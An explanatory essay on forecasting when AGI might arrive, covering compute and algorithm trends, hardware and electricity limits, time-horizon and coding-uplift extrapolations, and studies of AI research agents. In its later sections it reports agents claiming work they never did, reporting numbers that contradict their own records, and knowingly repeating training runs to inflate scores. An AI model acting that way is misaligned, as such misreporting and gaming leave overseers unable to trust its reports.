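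Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning compute for its R1 model, released in January 2025, and larger companies could afford a thousand times that. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning made up most of training compute by October 2026.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years and then stays there:

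| | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 100 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| Pretraining | 99 | 800 | 12,800 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 800 | 12,800 |

Compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold in the first two years and 16-fold in the next two. Even if developers gave up pretraining altogether, reinforcement learning compute could grow only 32-fold in the second period, because its share of training compute can't exceed 100%. If every tenfold increase brought the same improvement, the first two years would bring 2.9 such improvements and the next two 1.2. Compute for pretraining grows only eightfold while reinforcement learning's share is rising, and 16-fold afterwards.

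Some evidence suggests that each company gets this boost once. In November 2026, the forum user nostalgebraist compared companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. People have credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was later to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's speed-up is the same one OpenAI had earlier and gives no reason to expect another doubling.

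This doesn't mean progress is about to slow. As nostalgebraist reads the data, the scores kept rising in roughly a straight line after each break, and OpenAI's line has now lasted about two years. But the data on single companies are sparse, so a gradual slowdown would be hard to see.

#### Longer thinking

Developers can also use more compute when a model runs by letting it think longer before it answers. When OpenAI let o1 think up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems rose by a steady amount each time its thinking time grew by the same factor. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. When OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, they wrote over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which 80,000 Hours equates to about a thousand years of human thought.

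Longer thinking can substitute for training up to a point. Epoch AI estimated in 2023, in a figure cited by 80,000 Hours, that thinking 100,000 times longer could improve results as much as training with 1,000 times more compute. Developers pay for training once, but customers pay for longer thinking with every answer, so it mostly suits problems with very valuable solutions. Developers can also train a new model to give the slow model's answers immediately, then let the new model think for longer too. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go in much this way.

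Better "scaffolding", the software that gives a model memory and tools, needs little compute of its own. But letting a model think for longer needs a great deal, and the chips it uses can't be used for training at the same time. So this driver faces the same hardware limits as the others.

### What "the pace of scaling" refers to

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day and said that some models had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the total includes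 reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

The figure is far below the standard trend. 80,000 Hours' numbers imply that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold growth each year for three years would bring that to 1.3 × 10^27, but most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a thirteenth of this. They used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, so compute grew at most 1.7-fold a year. If effective compute still grew 12-fold a year, algorithms must have improved at least sevenfold a year, a little faster than Ho and colleagues estimated.

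This comparison is rough because it compares one company's ordinary models with a trend based on the industry's largest training runs. Kaplan also said "most", which allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He assumes perhaps 3 × 10^26 for the original Fable 5. Even that would be only 15 times GPT-4's compute, or growth of about 2.5 times a year.

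Google DeepMind gave a different explanation when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's usual trend in October 2026. It credited more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two accounts are compatible because Kaplan was explaining several years of growth, while Google DeepMind was explaining why one model beat a trend that already included steady algorithmic progress. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers use it to find better algorithms. A company can therefore train its models with modest compute and still need a huge amount for experiments.

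So "the pace of scaling" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates:

| What grows | Growth per year | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | about 4× | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute available for training and running all AI | about 3× | 80,000 Hours |
| OpenAI's stock of compute, by cost, 2024–2025 | 2.2× | Epoch AI |
| Compute used to train most 2026 Claude models, compared with GPT-4 | at most 1.7× | Kaplan |
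| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× to 6× | 80,000 Hours, Ho and colleagues |

Training compute can't grow faster than total compute forever. Each year, spending on AI chips has doubled and the chips have become about 1.6 times as efficient, so total compute has grown 3.2-fold a year. Training compute grew faster because developers made training's share of the total about 25% larger each year. A share that started at 30% would reach 100% in five and a half years, and a company would run short of chips to serve customers long before then.

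Whether a forecast's condition has held depends on which quantity it uses. If a 2023 forecast had been conditional on each new frontier model using four times more compute every year, most of the 2026 Claude models would not have met the condition, while a forecast conditional on total compute growing threefold would still apply. McCandlish argues that training compute tracks the pace of AI less well than outsiders expected, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research.

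### Money, chips and electricity

The companies building AI already spend far more on it than it brings in. Google is spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026 and plans to spend more in 2027, according to *谷歌DeepMind高管* (鲍奕龙 [Bao Yilong], 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This is about twice the yearly revenue of frontier AI, but that revenue figure excludes Google's own Gemini, and the equipment will last several years. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending, and warned of an "air pocket", in which companies have built the data centres but the revenue has not arrived.

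According to Sekhon, investors are funding AI mainly because they expect it to learn to improve itself. Funding therefore depends on investors expecting fast progress, and a disappointing year or two could cut the spending that the next advance would need.

AI companies seem able to afford the growth in training compute for the next two years. Google, Microsoft, Meta and others are spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that, according to 80,000 Hours, could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, more than the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project and comparable to investment in railways during the industrial revolution. Companies could finance it only if AI also earned trillions, which 80,000 Hours thinks could happen in one to three years on current trends.

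Chips are a harder limit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently, it used its most advanced production lines mainly for mobile phone chips, so AI companies could get more chips by displacing phone makers, without waiting for new factories. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, so their share can double once more at most. If AI chip output has to double every year to keep total compute on trend, taking over the other half would supply about one more year of growth, plus whatever TSMC adds by expanding capacity in the meantime.

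After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds chip factories (fabs). Each fab needs ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If the chips themselves also improved by 30% a year, total compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, hence its figure of about 50% annual growth. The 20% rests largely on remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel, though it agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project.

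Electricity could run short at about the same time. Even if AI chip sales stay at their current level, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to 8.4%. The highest is from the research organisation RAND, which expects AI to need 117 gigawatts. The US is on course to add almost 160 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2024 and 2028, so on RAND's figures AI would need nearly three-quarters of the addition. The country has expanded its electricity supply this quickly before, but local opposition or a shortage of skilled workers could delay new power stations.

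### Lead times

Even when a company has the money, larger projects take longer to finish. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different levels of spending on compute:

| Main task | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
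| Building a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the overall lead time. Epoch argued that this would slow growth because investors pay for one expansion at a time and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Longer lead times delay each of those decisions. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035.

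The estimate concerns a company's whole stock of compute. Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. Lead times can also vary. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years. Epoch thought a tenfold increase might add as little as four months to the lead time.

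The part of the argument about cautious investors looks weaker than it did in 2025. Google planned to raise its spending in 2027 even though, as Sekhon admitted, revenue didn't yet justify it. The physical delays are harder to avoid. If construction of a fab begins in December 2026 and takes four to five years, the fab will open between late 2030 and late 2031. Nearly all the chips relevant to a forecast of AGI by 2030 will therefore come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

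### Researchers

Better algorithms require researchers as well as chips. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so keeping progress constant takes more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled over the same period. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years.

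If OpenAI keeps growing at the same rate, its workforce would increase tenfold to 30,000 employees in 2029 and tenfold again to 300,000 in 2033. Many employees work on sales and products, so the number of researchers could grow at a different rate. 80,000 Hours thinks the research workforce needs to double every one to three years. It expects this to remain possible until the end of the decade and to become difficult in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

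If a slowdown in chips held back compute growth, the shortage of talented researchers would become a problem several years sooner. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that doubles its research staff every two years while its research compute triples every year speeds up its software progress 2.0-fold a year. If compute growth drops to 50% a year, the rate falls to about 1.45-fold. To restore the twofold rate by hiring alone, the company would need to multiply its research staff by about 2.5 every year.

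### Whether the limits would give way

Large revenues could loosen most of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years. If AI earned trillions of dollars, AI companies could help TSMC and ASML expand far beyond what either would risk by itself.

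High AI revenue makes it more likely that a slowdown in compute growth would be temporary, but it does less to prevent one around 2029, because new fabs take years to build. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion in 2028 and immediately paid for new fabs, Epoch's lead times imply that they would open in 2032 or 2033, after growth in compute had probably already slowed. Fab upgrades could help by 2030, but only if ASML could deliver the machines.

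80,000 Hours also argues that a new driver has appeared each time an old one seemed to be running out, as reinforcement learning did in 2024. Researchers notice when a method is giving diminishing returns and start looking for another. By this account, a new driver appears every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. The next might come from models that learn from very little data or keep learning after their release.

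This is a reasonable argument for expecting progress to continue through 2028. It is weaker after that, because past drivers of progress all arrived while compute and the number of researchers were growing extremely fast. 80,000 Hours makes its argument conditional on both continuing to grow. We can't tell from a few examples during rapid growth how often new drivers would appear once growth had slowed.

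80,000 Hours therefore expects that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will earn enough and do enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress will slow. If AI that can contribute substantially to AI research hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given later year falls. Extending the recent trend to 2028 mostly assumes that the current drivers of progress continue, while extending it to 2035 also assumes that AI removes the limits on its own growth.

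### What could interrupt AI development

A recession could stop the trend sooner. Because AI companies spend ahead of their revenue, they depend on investors who might withdraw in a financial crisis. 80,000 Hours thinks a serious crisis could delay larger training runs by several years. Existing data centres would keep working, so researchers could still improve algorithms, though with fewer new chips for their experiments.

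A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be more abrupt. It would probably destroy most of TSMC's fabs and halt the supply of leading AI chips. When total compute triples every year, two-thirds of next year's compute doesn't exist yet, and most of that would be lost. TSMC already has fabs in Arizona, and an emergency programme to build more might restore some supply within a couple of years. War could also lead governments to invest heavily in AI. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. That estimate is nearly two years old, but if it is roughly right, a forecast that assumes uninterrupted chip supply leaves out a substantial risk.

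Governments could also slow AI deliberately. 80,000 Hours considers a crackdown driven by public opposition possible, but doubts it would last forever, because advanced AI would bring large military and economic advantages. One difficulty in designing the rules is deciding which models to cover. According to Anthropic's figures, a law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. IT之家 reports that since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

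AI companies might also agree to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for them to coordinate on "pacing the frontier". According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, one of Amodei's proposals would have companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. In late November it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing the risk of AI improving itself without enough human control. Six weeks is a little over a third of the recent doubling time for time horizons, so such a delay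 barely affects a forecast unless companies repeat it.

Shifting compute away from research would slow progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would fall to about 58% of its previous rate if the researchers stayed the same. But if the company's total compute kept tripling every year, its research compute would return to its old level in about 13 months. For the slowdown to last, the research share would have to keep falling or total compute would have to grow more slowly.

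The companies would also have to trust one another. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job its chips run, and they believe that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The audits would cover only chips that the auditors know about. About 64,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in two months at typical efficiency, and xAI put more chips than that into the first Colossus. backslashN worries that clusters too small for an international agreement to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or already can. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models probably still take more than 10^26 operations. But the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 5 × 10^25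 in a year, and an agreement that monitored only large clusters would have to cover smaller ones every year to keep working.

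## Turning a trend into an arrival date for AGI

To turn a steady doubling trend into a date, a forecaster needs the measure's present level, its doubling time, and a threshold, meaning the level at which the forecaster thinks AGI (or some other milestone) will have arrived:

time to arrival = doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Going from 3 hours to 24 hours, for example, takes three doublings, because it is an eightfold increase. If each doubling takes four months, the wait is a year.

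### Three worked dates

In September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's suite. People work about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, so models were 5.8 doublings short of a work-month and 9.4 short of a work-year. The table shows when they would get there at the doubling time since 2024 (four months) and at the older one (seven months):

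| Threshold at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | October 2029 | March 2032 |

These dates depend most on the doubling time. Using seven months instead of four makes every wait 75% longer, which adds 28 months for year-long tasks. The threshold and the present level matter much less. With a four-month doubling time, a forecaster would have to raise the threshold from one work-year to about 130 to get the same delay. If models could really manage only 90-minute tasks, each date would be one doubling time later.

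Todd makes the same extrapolation and finds that models would be able to do month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. He thinks a model that could do month-long tasks might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and that companies could run millions of copies of it. That would be a very large change, but it wouldn't be AGI, because METR's tasks cover only software, AI research and cybersecurity.

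Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the result grows exponentially. Their simplest model has three parameters. Kokotajlo's best guesses for them are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

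The threshold is less of a problem here than it is for time horizons. The group's full model implies 32x instead of 20x, but this delays the date by less than four months. People disagree much more about the present level. METR found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study from early 2026, though it thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x in April. With Kokotajlo's other two guesses unchanged, the date depends on the present uplift as follows:

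| Present coding uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.04x (bottom of METR's range) | April 2030 |
| 1.2x (top of METR's range) | May 2029 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's guess) | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Correcting for the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo settled on five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He argues that staff who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the trend much. But some of the growth may come from a change of method, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric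 mean.

Extrapolating revenue gives a date for something closer to AGI. Todd extrapolates from about $100 billion a year to $10 trillion, at which point he thinks AI could probably do most remote work. This hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. If revenue grows threefold a year, it doubles every seven and a half months and reaches $10 trillion in late 2030. If it grows 5.5-fold a year, the rate for the first nine months of 2026, it reaches $10 trillion in mid-2029.

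Todd chose $10 trillion because he thought $1 trillion was too low, while $100 trillion would nearly match world output. White-collar workers earn roughly a quarter of world output, or about $25 trillion. AI could replace all of them and still earn much less than that, because automation would make their work cheaper. Companies also take time to adopt new systems, so a system that had just reached $10 trillion would probably earn several times more once fully adopted. If revenue triples each year, AI would reach $1 trillion in late 2028 and $100 trillion in early 2033.

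The formula gives a date for any growth rate, even an implausible one. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin extrapolated Anthropic's revenue growth over the previous three months and found that the company's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by tying revenue to AI capability instead of to the date. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If slower growth in computing power made the index rise more slowly, forecast revenue would grow more slowly too.

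The group's three methods (time horizons, uplift and revenue) give similar dates for the Automated Coder. The same people chose the parameters for all three and fed them into the same underlying model, so the agreement deserves less weight than Kokotajlo gave it. He was struck that the methods agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

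### Upward curves and the choice of threshold

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Even slight superexponential growth changes the date considerably. If the next doubling of the 80% time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, models reach year-long tasks in October 2028, a year earlier than in the table. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, they get there in July 2031. These cases are hard to tell apart with a few years of noisy data.

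One reason to expect an upward curve is that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Someone who can run a month-long project already knows how to plan, track progress and recover from mistakes, and may need to learn little more to run a year-long one. If AI is similar, going from a month to a year should be easier than going from five minutes to an hour, although both are twelvefold increases.

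Coding uplift could curve upwards for a different reason. If AI does some share of coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, uplift is 2x when AI does half the work, 10x when it does 90%, and 20x when it does 95%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the uplift, as the first 50% did. If AI does everything, people no longer limit the speed. In the full AI Futures model, the doubling time therefore shrinks as the Automated Coder approaches. AI could also bend all of these trends by speeding up AI research.

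An upward curve would also ease the worry that no finite task length corresponds to AGI. An AI that matched skilled people at every task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon passes every finite length by January 2030. The year-long and infinite horizons arrive only 15 months apart, so for a forecaster who expects this kind of growth, the choice of threshold matters far less than the choice of curve.

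A finite threshold can also be wrong. It may be too high if companies can split a year-long project into month-long pieces and have AI do each one. It may be too low if real jobs contain something the test tasks leave out, in which case even a ten-year horizon on those tasks would not be enough. Lifland and colleagues favour uplift partly for this reason. They define the Automated Coder by how useful AI is to a company compared with its engineers, and uplift measures something close to that.

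### Work that is hard to check

Even a correct forecast of when AI will be able to do month-long coding tasks gives a date for AGI only if AI improves similarly at other work. The best argument against this, in Todd's view as set out by 80,000 Hours, is that AI may become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but remain poor at work that is ill-defined, takes months and depends on a lot of background knowledge. Such work is hard to teach through reinforcement learning because nobody can quickly check the results, and little of it appears in training data.

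Most professional jobs involve a lot of this work. Besides writing code, software engineers decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and work to understand huge programs. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer still needs 55% of the original time, so productivity rises only 1.8-fold. The objection applies to the trends as well as the threshold. Once AI had automated the checkable tasks, revenue from AI would stop growing, freely available models would catch up with the best ones, and companies would struggle to pay for further progress.

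In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they point out that most tests of this possibility use tasks with easily checked answers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

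They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, which surprised most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Their initial hypotheses were also much like those of the human researchers. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments, and never fundamentally changed direction again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats instead of rethinking the study.

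Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and found nearly all the same failures. A larger test in the natural sciences, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), had a similar result. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers following up unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. In 114, the agent failed an integrity check, most often by claiming work it had never done or reporting numbers that didn't match its own records.

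Both studies show a wide gap between agents' technical skill and the quality of their research, but a single round of testing can't show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with new models, which would reveal the trend. This matters to forecasters because a constant lag would only add a fixed delay to AGI's arrival, while a growing one would keep pushing the date back. The same applies to the gap that Naam found between tests and real work.

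Todd replies that AI is also improving quickly on messy work, from a lower starting point. METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite. Training on checkable problems seems to teach some general skills, since OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it. In January 2026 the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin complained that AI's work was insightful for a few sentences and then "all garbage". By May he described agents that did in hours or days what his highly trained staff did in weeks or months.

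These examples are encouraging, but most of METR's messier tasks are still much tidier than a research project, and one executive's impressions are weak evidence about other jobs. The failed research papers offer a better reason for optimism. The agents' AI reviewer found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised and never recommended acceptance. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgments as a training signal. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may simply reject everything.

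### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at a job over months by learning how the organisation works and what went wrong last time. Today's AI models stop learning when their training ends. They can keep notes and reread them, but experience doesn't change the network itself. Researchers call the missing ability "continual learning".

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence consists of learning quickly, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league in the video game StarCraft II after playing itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. They also adapt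 when opponents invent new strategies. Bouchard thinks research demands this kind of adaptation more than almost any other job.

One of Bouchard's supporting arguments, made in November 2025, was that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That argument no longer holds, because in 2026 language models solved many open problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem. Anyone who had relied on it should now give AGI a much higher probability. These results weaken the argument about learning speed less, because a mathematical problem doesn't change while a model is working on it.

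Progress so far has not depended on continual learning. Wiblin points out that coding agents went from frustrating to very useful in late 2025 with, as far as he could tell, no progress on it. Models became less likely to fail at each step, and that was enough to make them worth using for long tasks. The lack of continual learning therefore didn't hold back the trend in time horizons, but the tasks used to measure that trend hardly require it. The people whose completion times METR used as its human baseline were also seeing each program for the first time.

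Wiblin suggests that an employee who already knew the program well might finish some of these tasks in a tenth of the time. A three-hour horizon would be only 18 minutes if measured against such employees. Models would need another 3.3 doublings to make up the difference, which would delay the forecast dates by 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because a person on a year-long task is no longer a newcomer after six months and has much more time to benefit from what they learn.

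Todd thinks larger pretraining runs and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) might make continual learning unnecessary. A model could then read an organisation's whole history before starting work. If that isn't enough, AI may need a more fundamental breakthrough. People learn messy jobs from a few decades of experience, so this kind of learning must be possible in principle, but none of the three extrapolations can predict when researchers will work out how to build it into AI.

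### Uneven abilities

AGI has to do almost all cognitive tasks, so its arrival date depends on the essential ability that AI acquires last. If AI matched skilled people at coding in 2028 but at managing long projects only in 2034, AGI could not arrive before 2034, even if an index averaging the two abilities crossed its threshold years earlier.

AI's abilities are uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. Coding is supposed to be AI's strongest subject, so whether a task can be checked doesn't fully predict whether agents will fail at it. The 46% also suggests a 50% time horizon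 of around three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with over 16 hours in METR's September tests, according to 80,000 Hours.

Success rates hide some of this unevenness. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length completes a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. A company can let the model retry the middle third, but it still needs people for the tasks the model never completes, however many copies it runs.

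Todd accepts that AI's uneven abilities could keep people in the loop for years, but notes that AI often fails at a kind of task until "it suddenly doesn't." In early 2025, Claude 3.7 was terrible at playing Pokémon. Fable 5 has since finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, which is about as good as a human player. Cases like this are a good reason not to treat any one weakness as permanent, but they don't show that the last few weaknesses will disappear together, as most of them would have to for AGI.

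### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job made them much less productive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

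AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without being able to do either.

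Patel argues that these limits matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs partly because proofs lead to new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, even if nobody understands why they work. A system that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

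In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI to automate AI research first, and the faster research then to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. His forecast therefore depends on the pace rising sharply, not on extending a trend until it covers jobs like video editing, so someone who expects only the recent pace to continue can't use his dates.

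The argument holds only if AI research is mostly checkable. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods invented for one narrow purpose often turn out to be general, like the transformer, which researchers designed for translation. These answers are reasonable, though pretraining loss doesn't measure most of what models have gained from reinforcement learning since 2024.

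The models did badly on a more direct test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and a clear score to improve, which is the kind of problem Patel has in mind. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after a correction for slower training, and seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their results.

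This was one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result still makes "possibly months" hard to believe, because the models failed at research with a measurable goal, where they should have been strongest. A couple of years is more plausible if the improvement continues. Kirgis and colleagues point out that we could settle much of the remaining disagreement if we knew how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. Outsiders don't know this, so two forecasters can accept the same benchmark results and still disagree about when AI research will be automated.

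*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted on November 27, shows that researchers still disagree widely. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap overstates their disagreement because the milestones differ. When both were asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. If it can do so without long practice on each game, the objection about slow learning will be much weaker.

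## How a slowdown in computing power would delay AGI

A constant doubling time assumes that whatever drives the trend keeps growing at its old rate. Growth in computing power may slow, because each larger expansion takes longer to build, as Epoch AI estimated, and chip production is approaching its limits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly. It concludes that growth in the time horizon would slow in proportion, so halving the growth rate of compute would double the doubling time. The paper forecasts time horizons, not AGI, so its delays apply to AGI only if a forecaster uses a time horizon as the threshold.

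### The two equations

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute (algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C):

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function, and doubling A does exactly as much for the horizon as doubling C.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

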